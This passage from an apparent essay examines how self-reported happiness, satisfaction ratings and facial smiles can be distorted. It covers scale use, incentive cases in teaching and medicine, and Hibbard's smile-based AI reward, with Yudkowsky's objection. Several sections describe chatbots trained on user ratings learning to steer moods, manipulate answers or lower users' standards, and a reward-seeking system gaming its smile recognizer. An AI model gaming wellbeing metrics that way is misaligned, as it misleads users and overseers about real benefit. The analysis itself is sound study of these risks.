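where $r$ is the person's answer, $s$ is the answer an average respondent would give in the same state, $a$ shifts all the person's answers up or down, and $b$ stretches or squeezes them.

The same equation can separate a scale shift from a real change. Suppose respondents on average rate two circles 40 and 80. In January, Maria gives the circles the same ratings and rates her life 60. In June, she rates the circles 52 and 84, and her life 68. Her $b$ is now $(84-52)/(80-40) = 0.8$, and her $a$ is $52 - 0.8 \times 40 = 20$. Solving $68 = 20 + 0.8s$ gives $s = 60$, so her satisfaction hasn't changed, and the extra 8 points come from a change in how she uses the scale.

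Real answers are much noisier than Maria's. With a realistic number of calibration questions, estimates for individuals are biased and imprecise, so Benjamin and colleagues corrected group statistics instead. The corrections barely changed which demographic groups had higher life satisfaction, but they changed some results for anxiety. They had the largest effect on inequality, where accounting for both random error and differences in how people use the scale reduced the estimated variance in wellbeing by more than half.

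Only about three-fifths of the differences in scale use applied to all kinds of question. The rest were specific to a topic, which limits how well ratings of gray circles could detect a chatbot's influence. After months of hearing that their life is going well, a user might call the same life an 8 instead of a 7 and still rate the circles as before. A life-satisfaction vignette might catch the change, but the chatbot could also have altered how the user thinks about other people's lives.

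Economists often account for differences in how people use rating scales by comparing each person only with their own earlier answers. This removes the effect of permanent habits but not of habits that change. For example, Tongans who won places to migrate to New Zealand reported standing no higher on a ladder of welfare than applicants who had stayed behind, despite earning much more. Yet when asked where they had stood in Tonga, they chose a position 0.75 of a rung below their current one. Perhaps they had come to judge their old lives by their new neighbors' standards. Their current answers alone would not have shown the improvement they saw in their own lives.

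Life events can also change what people consider when they rate their lives. *Does response shift impact interpretation of change* reports that people whose marital status had changed paid more attention to independence and to what they would leave behind when they assessed their quality of life, while people whose work had changed paid more attention to relationships. A widow whose rating climbs from 5 back to 7 may have stopped counting marriage. In that research, questionnaires on one narrow topic were less affected by these changes than broad ones, probably because they leave people less room to decide what matters. The answer scale can also affect results. Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, randomly varied the scales in an American survey and found that finer scales gave more reliable answers, but that the choice of scale affected how wellbeing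 related to demographic characteristics.

### Deciding what to admit

People may knowingly overstate their happiness, because admitting to being unhappy can feel like admitting to failure, and complaining to a friendly stranger can feel rude. To isolate this effect, a researcher can ask the same people the same question twice, once aloud and once on a form. Gabriella Conti and Stephen Pudney (2011) compared such answers about job satisfaction in a large British panel survey and found that people tended to report higher satisfaction to the interviewer than on the form.

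The OECD notes that people report higher wellbeing by phone than face to face, even though an interviewer is less present by phone. The interviewer's presence therefore can't be the only thing that affects their answers. People may find it easier to confide in someone they can see.

It isn't clear how this applies to chatbots. Some users would probably be more candid with a machine because it can't think less of them. Others, after weeks of friendly conversation, may be reluctant to tell it that their lives haven't improved. Either way, a company that moves its wellbeing question from an outside survey into the chat window changes the audience for the answers, and should expect the average to change even if wellbeing doesn't.

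### Can researchers average the answers at all?

Even when people answer honestly and use the scale consistently, their ratings only rank levels of happiness. A 7 means happier than a 6, but the step from 6 to 7 may not be as large as the step from 2 to 3. *The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that this undermines most comparisons of average happiness.

Here is an invented example. Two chatbots have 100 users each, and every user picks one of three answers.

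| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average with labels 1, 2, 3 | Average with labels 1, 2.5, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 10 | 70 | 20 | 2.10 | 2.45 |
| Chatbot B | 30 | 25 | 45 | 2.15 | 2.28 |

Switching from the usual labels to the new ones puts A ahead of B, even though nobody has changed their answer and the three answers stay in the same order. The new labels place "very happy" only slightly above "pretty happy," so B's extra very happy users no longer make up for its extra unhappy ones. The ranking can reverse because B has more users at both ends of the scale. If B had fewer unhappy users and more very happy ones, no relabeling that kept the order could put A ahead.

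To get around the labels, researchers often assume that happiness follows a bell curve underneath the categories and estimate the curve's average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ for each group. Bond and Lang show that this ranks the groups reliably only if the spreads are exactly equal. Suppose group A has $\mu = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, and group B has $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1.5$. A has the higher average, but if true happiness is $e^h$, where $h$ is the position on the bell curve, the average becomes $e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$, which is 1.82 for A and 3.08 for B. The transformation keeps every person in the same order but favors the group with the wider spread. If the group that is ahead has the wider spread, a mirror-image transformation, $-e^{-ch}$ with a large enough $c$, can put it behind.

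Bond and Lang applied these tests to nine well-known areas of happiness research, including the effect of disability and the relationship between happiness and age. In every area, the data did not meet the conditions for ranking groups without assuming how happiness is distributed, and plausible transformations reversed the standard results. The tests also consistently rejected the hypothesis that different groups translate feelings into answers in the same way.

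The main reply is that some relabelings are much more believable than others. Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, argue that people use scales roughly linearly, and find that for many demographic variables in German data a reversal is either impossible or requires implausible labels. *The comparability of subjective scales* suggests that people use scales this way because they want to be understood, so they read a scale as they expect others to, and the obvious reading is that the steps are equal. Kaiser and Oswald also found a nearly linear relationship between people's satisfaction with a job or home and their likelihood of leaving it, which fits this view.

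Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured scale use directly. They asked 1,127 American and British adults to position the numbers 0 to 10 along a line so that the gaps matched what they had meant when rating their lives. The researchers then scored each person's departure from equal steps as

$$C = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{largest possible standard deviation}},$$

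which is 0 for equal steps and 1 if the whole scale consists of a single jump. The average was 0.17 among people who passed the checks. Randomly placed numbers would have scored about 0.3. In an earlier survey, Kaiser and Lepinteur had people rate their own height and weight from 0 to 10 and then compared the ratings with their actual measurements, which gave 0.11 for height and 0.15 for weight. The methods disagreed about where on the scale the wide gaps were, but they all pointed to mild distortion.

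The researchers also reanalyzed the results of 73 published papers on wellbeing. About 60% of the results can be reversed if any order-preserving labels are allowed. With labels no more uneven than people plausibly use, the figure is about 25%, and lower for precise estimates and natural experiments. This seems like a good answer to the claim that happiness data show nothing, but a quarter is still a lot. The relative sizes of effects depend more on the labels than their directions do. Unemployment almost certainly lowers life satisfaction and income raises it, but how much income would make up for unemployment varies substantially with the labels. An AI assistant would need to know that amount to advise someone on whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid, riskier one.

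In the chatbot example, moving the middle label from 2 to about 2.11 (a $C$ of 0.11) is enough to produce a tie. That is well within the range people seem to use, although the comparison is rough because the 0.17 comes from a scale with more steps. Developers choosing between similar versions of a product will often face such near-ties. Comparing the full distributions of answers, or at least the medians, which relabeling can't reverse, would tell them more than comparing averages.

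### When people lower their standards

In the cases so far, the person's answer changed while their life stayed the same. Adaptation is harder to classify because the person may sincerely have come to want less. The economist Amartya Sen, whom Deaton quotes, worried about people who are hungry, ill and badly housed but report being happy because they have learned "to take pleasures in small mercies." In Sen's view, their happiness is real and good but a poor guide to how their lives are going.

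Deaton agrees that governments shouldn't base policy on a measure that rises as people get used to misery, but points out that researchers can check which measures do. Across countries, the average ladder score correlates at .83 with the logarithm of income per person, while reports of happiness on the previous day are only weakly related to income. People in poor countries often have happy days, but generally recognize that their lives are going badly. Sen's objection therefore applies less to the ladder than to questions about feelings. But ladder scores dropped by 0.6 when Gallup asked about politics, so the measure less affected by adaptation may be easier to influence in the moment.

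An adaptive preference is a desire that has shrunk to fit what is available. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster compares it to the fable's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides they were sour. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately changing what you want. For example, a runner with ruined knees might give up on marathons and learn to love swimming. She can no longer run marathons, she chose her new goal, and she would probably approve of the change if someone described it to her. On most accounts of wellbeing, she is better off than if she had kept grieving over marathons.

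A man whose manager humiliates him every week complains to a chatbot, which tells him that most jobs are like this and helps him find something to be grateful for each evening. His reported job satisfaction rises from 3 to 6. A hedonist would ask whether he dreads Mondays less or has only stopped saying so. If he does feel better, the hedonist would count that as a gain, though perhaps not compared with how he might have felt in another job. A desire theorist would ask whether he would still accept his lower standard for a job if he knew that other employers were hiring and that the chatbot had talked him out of looking. On an objective list that includes being treated with respect, he has gained very little.

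Kaiser and Oswald's work on quitting suggests why this matters, because dissatisfaction often prompts people to leave their jobs. It also offers a partial test, since a mere shift in how the man uses the scale would leave him as likely to quit as when he answered 3. If the chatbot has actually lowered his standards, he will probably stay, and his 6 will predict his behavior as well as anyone else's 6. The score would then pass a standard check of validity even though he would have been better off leaving.

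### What a conversational AI can reach

A chatbot can affect every one of these steps, though probably not equally. The weather research suggests that a slightly better mood does little to change how people rate their whole lives, so cheering users up before asking may not be the most effective tactic. Comparisons seem to have a larger effect. A few political questions lowered ratings by 0.6 of a rung, even though they weren't designed to depress people. A chatbot that remembers a user's history can prompt such a comparison by bringing up last year's debts or a cousin's divorce just before the question.

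Over a longer period, an AI system can influence what the numbers mean. If people read a scale the way they expect others to, a system that tells millions of users that 7 is a wonderful score may gradually change how they expect others to read it. The system can also talk people out of wanting things, for better or worse. When a chatbot asks the question, it controls the wording and timing, and users may not want to disappoint it.

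If users give higher ratings just after listing the good things in their lives, training a chatbot on those ratings will make it more likely to ask for such a list before it asks for a rating. This can happen even if the chatbot has no information about survey research.

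## What happened when people were rewarded for higher satisfaction scores?

Universities use students' ratings to decide which professors to promote, and American health plans use patients' ratings to set part of some doctors' pay. These ratings are self-reports about a service, so they are only indirect evidence about measures of wellbeing. But the people being rated want high scores and can influence them, which isn't the case in the usual validation studies of happiness measures.

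### Student evaluations of teaching

A professor can earn good ratings by teaching well or by making a course easy and pleasant. Most data don't show which, because students choose their professors and professors often grade their own students. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) avoids both problems by studying the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to sections of its required courses. Everyone in introductory calculus follows the same syllabus and takes the same exam, and each professor grades one question for the whole course, so a lenient professor can't favor their own students. The students must then take further mathematics and engineering courses, even if they major in the humanities. Their results in those courses show how well the calculus professor prepared them.

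Students of higher-rated professors tended to do better in calculus (rank correlation of .36) and worse in the later courses (−.31). This pattern held for all six rating questions that Carrell and West report. The professor whose students did worst in the later courses had the sixth-best ratings. Students of less experienced instructors without doctorates did better in calculus and worse afterward. All the professors saw the exam in advance, and Carrell and West speculate that the junior ones taught more narrowly toward it.

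The effects on any one student were small. A calculus professor one standard deviation better than average raised results by about 5% of a standard deviation, whether measured in calculus or in later courses. The study also compares professors with one another, so it doesn't show that anyone changed their teaching to get better ratings. Even without such changes, a dean who promoted the highest-rated calculus professors would have tended to pick those whose students did worse in later courses.

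Other researchers have compared ratings with exam results across many sections of the same course. *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement*, a meta-analysis of 41 such studies, found an average correlation of .43 between instructors' ratings and their students' achievement, and described this as strong support for the ratings. But Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, concluded that ratings and learning are unrelated. Even if the older figure is right, it is close to the .36 at the academy, where students of higher-rated instructors did worse in later courses. The older meta-analysis also found stronger correlations when students knew their final grades before rating the instructor, as we would expect if some of them gave higher ratings because they got good grades.

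In a randomized trial, Hessler, Pöpping and colleagues (2018) found that students who got cookies during a session rated their course higher than students who didn't (*Availability of cookies during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching*). The cookies may have made the session more enjoyable, but they presumably didn't help students learn.

### Patient satisfaction, spending and mortality

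Doctors face a similar temptation when patients ask for tests or drugs they don't need. Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, measured satisfaction using a national survey of 51,946 American adults, who rated their health care from 0 to 10 and reported how often their doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. Compared with the least satisfied quarter, the most satisfied quarter had 8.8% higher health spending the following year, were more likely to enter a hospital, and had a 26% higher risk of death over an average of 3.9 years. These figures adjust for age, income, insurance, chronic disease, reported health and other factors.

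Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors please patients by agreeing to their requests, and that the resulting unnecessary care sometimes harms the patients. They cite earlier research in which doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to provide discretionary services, such as advanced scans for recent back pain. That research comes closer than the mortality figures to showing an effect of the reward itself.

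The mortality result has drawn a lot of criticism. According to a UCLA presentation, medical care could have prevented only 21% of the deaths, and more than half of the most satisfied patients reported worse experiences a year later. *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* (Xu, Buta and colleagues, 2015) reanalyzed the data and found that only one of the five questions, about time spent with the patient, predicted death, which may be because doctors spend more time with people who are dying.

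Several of the original researchers then repeated the study with 92,952 people and a two-year follow-up in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019). They found no relationship between satisfaction and mortality after adjusting for demographic and social factors alone. After also adjusting for self-rated health, they found that the most satisfied quarter of patients had 57% higher odds of dying than the least satisfied quarter. This relationship appeared only in women, which nobody had predicted. Jerant and colleagues argue that hidden illness is an unlikely explanation, because the satisfied patients reported better health and the relationship remained after further adjustment for chronic conditions and use of care.

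A result like this could still arise if some people rate everything generously, including their doctor and their own health. If a generous rater and a harsh rater both call their health "good," the generous one is probably sicker. Among people with the same self-rated health, satisfied patients would then be more likely to die, even if no doctor had harmed anyone. The adjustment for chronic conditions weakens this explanation, but patients reported those conditions themselves, and a count of diseases doesn't measure their severity.

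Researchers can avoid this problem by getting the ratings and the other data from different patients. Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, did this for 100,743 American primary care professionals. They used insurance claims to measure how often each professional's patients received eight services of little benefit, such as prostate cancer tests for men over 75, and took ratings from a separate survey of almost entirely different patients. They then divided the professionals into tenths by the amount of unnecessary care. On most questions, average ratings differed by no more than 0.058 points out of 10 between any two tenths. The exception was waiting time, which patients rated 0.45 points worse where unnecessary care was most common. At least among older Americans, professionals whose patients receive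 more unnecessary care don't seem to get better ratings.

Good ratings may even be a sign of good hospitals. Hospitals are hard to compare because sicker patients often go to different ones from healthier patients, but people in an ambulance have less choice. *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality* (Doyle, Graves and Gruber, 2017) compared similar patients from the same area who were taken to different hospitals because ambulance companies have preferred hospitals. An improvement of two standard deviations on a composite quality score reduced deaths and readmissions by roughly 15%. Higher satisfaction scores also predicted better outcomes, according to The Incidental Economist's *Finding the signal in the noise of hospital quality metrics*.

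Random or nearly random assignment, as in the ambulance study and at the Air Force Academy, accounts for differences between the groups of people giving ratings, while separate samples account for the habits of individual raters. Fenton's design has neither safeguard, so the evidence that satisfaction accompanies better hospital care is stronger than the evidence that satisfaction causes patient deaths. None of these studies randomly assigned some doctors to have their pay tied to ratings and then followed their patients, which would be the most direct test of the reward's effect.

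### Antibiotics for colds

A rating of a single visit may be easier to influence than a rating of six months of care. Viruses cause the vast majority of colds and bronchitis, and antibiotics don't work against viruses, so a prescription usually brings the patient a risk of side effects and no benefit. In a Cleveland Clinic study of 8,437 telemedicine visits for respiratory infections, reported by Healthcare Dive, about 66% of visits ended with an antibiotic prescription. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) covers 47,695 rated visits at a company that trains its doctors and nurse practitioners to explain why antibiotics won't help. Only 14.8% of those visits ended with an antibiotic.

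| What the patient received | Top rating, Cleveland Clinic study | Top rating, Kambam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 91% | 97.7% |
| Another drug | 86% | 95.6% |
| No prescription | 72% | 92.4% |

The gap between patients who got an antibiotic and those who got no prescription is 19 percentage points in the first study and about 5 in the second. Kambam and colleagues think the training may explain part of the difference, although their study also covered a narrower set of illnesses and a later period. They question whether such a small gap matters when nearly everyone gives five stars. It might matter to a doctor who worries about very bad reviews, since 2.4% of patients who got no prescription gave one star, compared with 0.1% of those who got an antibiotic.

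Neither study randomly assigned patients to prescriptions, and the pattern isn't universal. *Association of antibiotics with veteran visit satisfaction and antibiotic expectations* found nearly identical satisfaction among American veterans who did and didn't receive an antibiotic (67.7 and 66.9 points). *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care*, a review, reports lower satisfaction in practices that prescribe few antibiotics, but also high satisfaction among patients who get information and reassurance. Doctors can therefore often earn good ratings by informing and reassuring patients, though the temptation to prescribe instead depends on how much more time and skill this takes.

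### National happiness indices

Some economists expect governments to behave like the doctors in Fenton's explanation. In *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2008), Frey and Stutzer argued that governments shouldn't try to maximize their citizens' total happiness, even though researchers had become much better at measuring it. Frey and Gallus developed the measurement objection in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (2013). They accepted that average life satisfaction may be a good guide while little depends on it, but predicted that it would stop being one when a government made it the main goal of policy.

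They expect both respondents and governments to distort the index. A left-wing voter under a right-wing government might understate her happiness to punish it, and a supporter of the government might overstate hers. They risk nothing by lying because nobody can check their answers. If 30% of respondents understated their happiness by one point and 20% overstated it by one point, the average would fall by 0.1. The direction of the error therefore depends on how many people misreport in each direction and by how much.

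A government has many more options. It could influence the news before a survey, reorder the questions, leave out prisoners, or follow up with nonrespondents only in prosperous areas. It could discard very unhappy answers as insincere, or switch to another happiness measure that looks better. Frey and Gallus think a happiness index is easier to manipulate than national income because the answers don't correspond to any observable fact. *Happiness and public policies fundamental issues* (2022) repeats this comparison and argues that constitutional rules could reduce the distortion but not eliminate it.

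The argument about governments seems stronger than the one about respondents. One person's answer barely changes a national average, so a voter has little to gain by lying, although people may still enjoy expressing their anger. Political feelings can affect answers even when respondents aren't trying to influence the result, as they did in Gallup's surveys, and a statistical office could exploit this just by reordering its questionnaire.

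The recorded cases that Frey and Gallus cite all involve economic statistics. Governments have moved public debt off their books, left the long-term unemployed out of unemployment figures and, in Argentina, misreported inflation. These cases show that governments will manipulate numbers that voters care about. Frey and Gallus give no example of a government falsifying a happiness index, perhaps because no government has yet had enough to gain from it. Their claim that happiness would be easier to fake than economic statistics is plausible, but it remains a prediction.

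### How chatbots differ from teachers, doctors and governments

In all these cases, the party that wants a good score controls what people experience just before they give it. A lecturer can bring cookies, a telemedicine doctor decides on the prescription minutes before the app asks for a rating, and a government can choose the survey question that comes just before. Employers who score workers on how they smile at customers create a similar incentive, as do developers who train chatbots on user ratings.

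A chatbot's developer can collect far more ratings than any doctor can. The median clinician in Kambam's study had 172 visits for colds and bronchitis in a year. Suppose all 172 patients left a rating, and half got an antibiotic and had a 97.7% chance of giving five stars, while the other half got no prescription and had a 92.4% chance. The expected difference of 5.3 percentage points would be about 1.6 standard errors, so the clinician could easily mistake it for luck. With 10,000 visits of each kind, it would be about 17 standard errors. A company with millions of conversations can detect even smaller effects.

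A chatbot's developer also gets ratings faster and can link each one to a particular reply within seconds, whereas a professor typically gets them at the end of a course and has to guess what students liked. A lecturer brings the same cookies for everyone, but a chatbot that remembers past conversations can reassure one user and praise another's business plan, depending on what each has rated highly before.

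## Do smiles and other bodily signals show how happy someone is?

A smile is at most a sign of how someone feels at that moment, and it doesn't show whether they think their life is going well. Psychologists disagree about how closely faces follow even passing feelings. Faces still appeal to companies that want to know whether their chatbots are cheering people up, because a camera can take a new reading every second and avoids the problems of wording and memory that affect questionnaires.

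### How a face becomes a score

In 1978 the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System, which is still the standard method for describing facial movements. Trained coders watch a video frame by frame and note which "action units" occur, each of which is a visible movement produced by a particular muscle or group of muscles. In action unit 12, the zygomaticus major pulls up the corners of the lips, as it does in every smile. In action unit 6, the orbicularis oculi, a muscle around the eye, raises the cheeks and wrinkles the skin beside the eyes. A smile that combines the two is called a Duchenne smile, after Guillaume Duchenne, a nineteenth-century French physician who applied electric currents to people's faces to see what each muscle did.

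The system describes facial movements without interpreting them. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues report in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) that coders need many weeks of training, after which experts' agreement on individual action units approaches .80. Electrodes on the face are more sensitive because they detect muscle activity too slight to see, but people tolerate only a few at a time, and researchers have used them almost entirely in laboratories.

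Software is the only practical way to score the facial movements of millions of users. It agrees with expert coders more than 90% of the time when faces are well lit, posed and seen from the front. In a 2017 competition that used less controlled images, the accuracy of 38 algorithms fell below 83%. *More than just smiling* (Manokara, Teulings and colleagues, 2026) checked a commercial program against a human coder and kept only 10 of the 25 movements the program scores, because the two disagreed too much about the rest. Both parts of the Duchenne smile were among the 10. Software can therefore count smiles reasonably well, but working out what they mean is harder.

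### The Duchenne smile as a test of sincerity

Many psychologists believed that people couldn't tighten the muscle around the eye at will, so a smile that used it, called a Duchenne smile, would be very hard to fake. *The Duchenne smile*, a 1990 experiment, supported this idea by finding that Duchenne smiles occurred more often during pleasant films than unpleasant ones and accompanied reports of positive emotion, while other smiles did not.

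In an experiment by Sarah Gunnery and colleagues, 71% of 96 students successfully copied a Duchenne smile, the kind often considered genuine, from a photograph (Jarrett, 2012, *Most people can fake a genuine "Duchenne" smile*). The experiment didn't test whether people can smile convincingly while miserable, which may be harder than copying a photograph in a neutral mood.

Eye wrinkles may also be mostly a side effect of smiling broadly. In *Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile*, Girard, Shandar and colleagues analyzed 751 smiles from 136 volunteers who heard a joke, improvised a song, had darts thrown near their heads and held a hand in ice water. The strength of the eye movement predicted how amused people said they were, with a standardized coefficient of 0.22, but this dropped to 0.08 once the researchers accounted for how strongly the mouth was smiling. The eyes still added some information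 when the smile was broad, but the mouth mattered about three times as much.

*"Smiling Eyes" Likely Don't Signify True Happiness After All* (Spice, 2021) reports that Duchenne smiles, which wrinkle the skin around the eyes, made up 90% of smiles when volunteers reported positive emotion and 80% when they reported none. If half of all smiles come with positive emotion, seeing a Duchenne smile raises the probability of positive emotion from 50% to only $0.9/(0.9+0.8)$, or 53%. Seeing a smile without the eye wrinkles lowers it to $0.1/(0.1+0.2)$, or 33%, so the absence of wrinkles is more informative. Laboratory tasks with darts and ice water probably produce more nervous smiles than an evening at home does, so Duchenne smiles could be a better sign of positive emotion at home.

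*Duchenne Smiles as Honest Signals of Chronic Positive Mood* argues that Duchenne smiles evolved to signal a lasting good mood and that unhappy people find them difficult to produce. A reply, *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express*, reexamined the studies cited for this view and found them mostly inconclusive, irrelevant or misread.

### How often do faces match feelings?

Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on six emotions, including happiness. Their review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. For each emotion, they asked how reliably people make the expected face when they feel it, and how specific the face is to that emotion. They counted rates of 20% to 39% as weak evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 70% or more as strong.

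Reliability came out weak for spontaneous expressions. In a meta-analysis that the review cites, people made the expected face in an average of 22% of emotional episodes. Specificity was largely unknown, because most studies don't report how often people make the face without having the feeling. An app that infers happiness from a smile needs both numbers. If $p$ is the share of moments at which users are happy, $r$ the chance that a happy user smiles and $f$ the chance that any other user smiles, then

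$$P(\text{happy}\mid\text{smile}) = \frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}.$$

With invented values of $p=.40$, $r=.35$ and $f=.15$, the answer is 61%. If $f$ were .30, the answer would be 44%, only four percentage points above $p$.

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined studies that measured people's faces while they felt one of six emotions, including happiness. On average, the full predicted expression appeared 13% of the time, or 23% when partial expressions also counted. The intensity of the reported emotion correlated at .30 with the intensity of the predicted expression. The match was closest for disgust and weakest for surprise, with happiness in between. They concluded that these emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

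A published comment, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It points out that the association is up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology, and larger than about three-quarters of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. It also objects that Durán and Fernández-Dols left studies of "amusement" out of their main analysis of happiness, and left out studies that compared the same person at different moments. According to the comment, the association would probably be larger with those studies included.

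The two sides mostly disagree about what "reliably" means. A correlation of .30 is impressive for social psychology, where many influences act at once, and it is strong evidence that faces and feelings are connected. But differences in expression then account for only 9% of the differences in reported feeling, which isn't enough to read an individual's mood. That stricter standard seems right for judging an AI product, because the product would act on its readings. But the objection about excluded studies also matters here, because an app would usually compare a user's face today with the same user's face last week, which makes studies of the same person at different moments the most relevant.

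Facial expressions show how people feel much more reliably when averaged across many people than when read individually. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* collected people's reactions to 2,185 videos in North America, Europe and Japan, and found that the average facial response to a video predicted the average feeling very accurately, although individuals varied a lot. A developer could therefore learn quite a lot about which of two comedy clips people enjoy more by averaging thousands of facial responses. But if a chatbot gets everyone to smile out of politeness, the average will rise even if people feel no happier.

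People smile mainly at other people, so a smile may reflect politeness rather than happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second produced a Duchenne smile, and all eight in the first were interacting with someone at the time. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did. If people respond to a talking avatar as they do to an audience, giving a chatbot a face could make its users smile more without improving their moods.

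### Pleasant feelings without smiles

Optimizing for smiles would also favor some kinds of happiness over others. Manokara and colleagues asked 163 Dutch speakers to sit alone in front of a camera and recount times when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. They tested which facial movements were more likely during one emotion than across all 22. Smiling was more likely during eight emotions, including amusement, elation, sensory pleasure and schadenfreude (pleasure at someone else's misfortune). Nine others had different distinctive movements, such as raised eyebrows for hope and a raised chin for determination. Five, including awe and feeling respected, had no distinctive movement that the facial-analysis software could detect.

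The differences were small, and people retelling a story may not look the way they did when it happened. Still, a video app that picked the clips that produced the most smiles would probably show more people falling off skateboards and fewer clips that leave viewers grateful or moved. Its users might well be amused, but on most accounts of wellbeing they would be missing something the camera could not record.

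Professional actors' facial expressions are no more specific to one emotion than other people's. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) examined 604 photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of thirteen emotions, the actors portrayed only three, including happiness, with at least moderate reliability and specificity. One group of similar faces had the raised cheeks and upturned mouth of a Duchenne smile, but the scenarios the actors were responding to evoked interest, pride and surprise as well as happiness.

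### Does smiling make people happier?

If smiling caused happiness, a system that merely persuaded people to smile would do them some good. *When You're Smiling* recounts Darwin's observation that freely expressing an emotion seemed to intensify it. Psychologists now call this idea the facial feedback hypothesis.

In the best-known test, from 1988, Fritz Strack and colleagues had people hold a pen between their teeth, which produces something like a smile, or between their lips, which prevents one. The first group rated cartoons 0.82 points funnier on a ten-point scale, apparently without knowing that they were smiling. In 2016, 17 laboratories repeated the experiment and found an average difference of 0.03 points.

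Nicholas Coles then organized a larger project that included both believers and skeptics. The Many Smiles Collaboration (2022) tested 3,878 people in 19 countries. Some copied a smiling face in a photograph, some followed instructions to move particular facial muscles, and some held the pen. The first two methods raised reported happiness by a few tenths of a point on a seven-point scale, even when people had nothing pleasant to look at. The evidence for the pen method was inconclusive. An earlier meta-analysis of 138 studies by Coles and colleagues (2019) also found a small average effect of about 0.2 standard deviations.

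People told to smile can guess what the researchers expect, whereas holding a pen in the mouth hides the purpose, so part of the effect may come from people reporting more happiness than they feel. Even if the whole effect is real, a posed smile takes a smile detector from its lowest reading to its highest while the person feels only very slightly better for a few minutes, so nearly all of the rise in the reading is distortion.

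### Workplaces that require smiles

In 2021 the *Financial Times* and other outlets reported that a Canon subsidiary in Beijing had installed smile-recognition cameras in its offices. Employees had to smile before the system would let them enter a room or book a meeting. Canon said the cameras were meant to encourage a positive atmosphere.

When everyone has to smile to open a door, $r$ and $f$ in the formula above are both 1, so the probability that a smiling employee is happy is just $p$, the share of employees who were happy anyway. The camera still detects smiles well, but its readings no longer carry information about mood. Canon reported no comparison of employees' moods with and without the system, so we can't tell whether the doors made employees more cheerful, more resentful or neither.

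In 2024 the Japanese supermarket chain Aeon introduced a subtler system called Mr Smile. According to the *South China Morning Post*, the software scores shop workers on more than 450 elements, including facial expression, volume and tone of voice, and uses game-like challenges to encourage them to improve. Aeon adopted it in about 240 shops after a trial with some 3,400 staff in eight of them. The company said service attitude improved by up to 1.6 times within three months in the trial.

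That figure shows that workers can learn to score higher, though "up to" means it is the best result, not the typical one. The trial reported no separate measure of how the workers felt. This isn't a failure on Aeon's own terms, since the company wanted to please its customers, but the scores shouldn't be treated as evidence of a happier workforce. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild, who studied flight attendants in *The Managed Heart* (1983), called the management of feelings for pay "emotional labor." Later research has repeatedly found that workers who fake their feelings more also report more exhaustion, so smile scores could easily rise while wellbeing falls.

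The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as faces, voices or heart rate, in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, and violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Act's stated reasons for the ban include limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability, the same three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues identified.

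The ban has gaps that matter for measures of wellbeing. Under the Act, detecting an obvious expression such as a smile counts as emotion recognition only if the system uses it to infer an emotion. An employer that unlocks a door for anyone who smiles at a camera could therefore argue that the system doesn't infer emotions. The Act's definition of emotion recognition also requires biometric data, so it excludes software that estimates a worker's mood from typed messages. And the ban doesn't cover a companion app that infers emotions from its user's face at home, although other parts of the Act regulate emotion recognition there.

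### From Hibbard's proposal to laughter as a reward

In *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make very capable AI systems care about people. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more powerful ones as their basic values, with human happiness as a reward and unhappiness as a punishment.

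Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that a recognizer trained on photographs of smiling and frowning people might learn the wrong rule. It would work on similar photographs, but many rules would fit the training examples equally well, and some would also give a high score to a microscopic picture of a smiley face. A system rewarded for high scores and powerful enough to rearrange matter could manufacture such pictures in enormous numbers, and would earn more reward that way than by looking after people.

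Hibbard replied that any machine this capable would recognize expressions better than humans do, and would never mistake a molecular picture for a person. That is a reasonable claim about recognition, but in the 2001 proposal the reward comes from what the simpler machine learned. The powerful system could recognize real smiles and still be rewarded for something else. Hibbard's answer works only if engineers keep replacing the recognizer inside the reward as the system improves, and the system doesn't prevent this.

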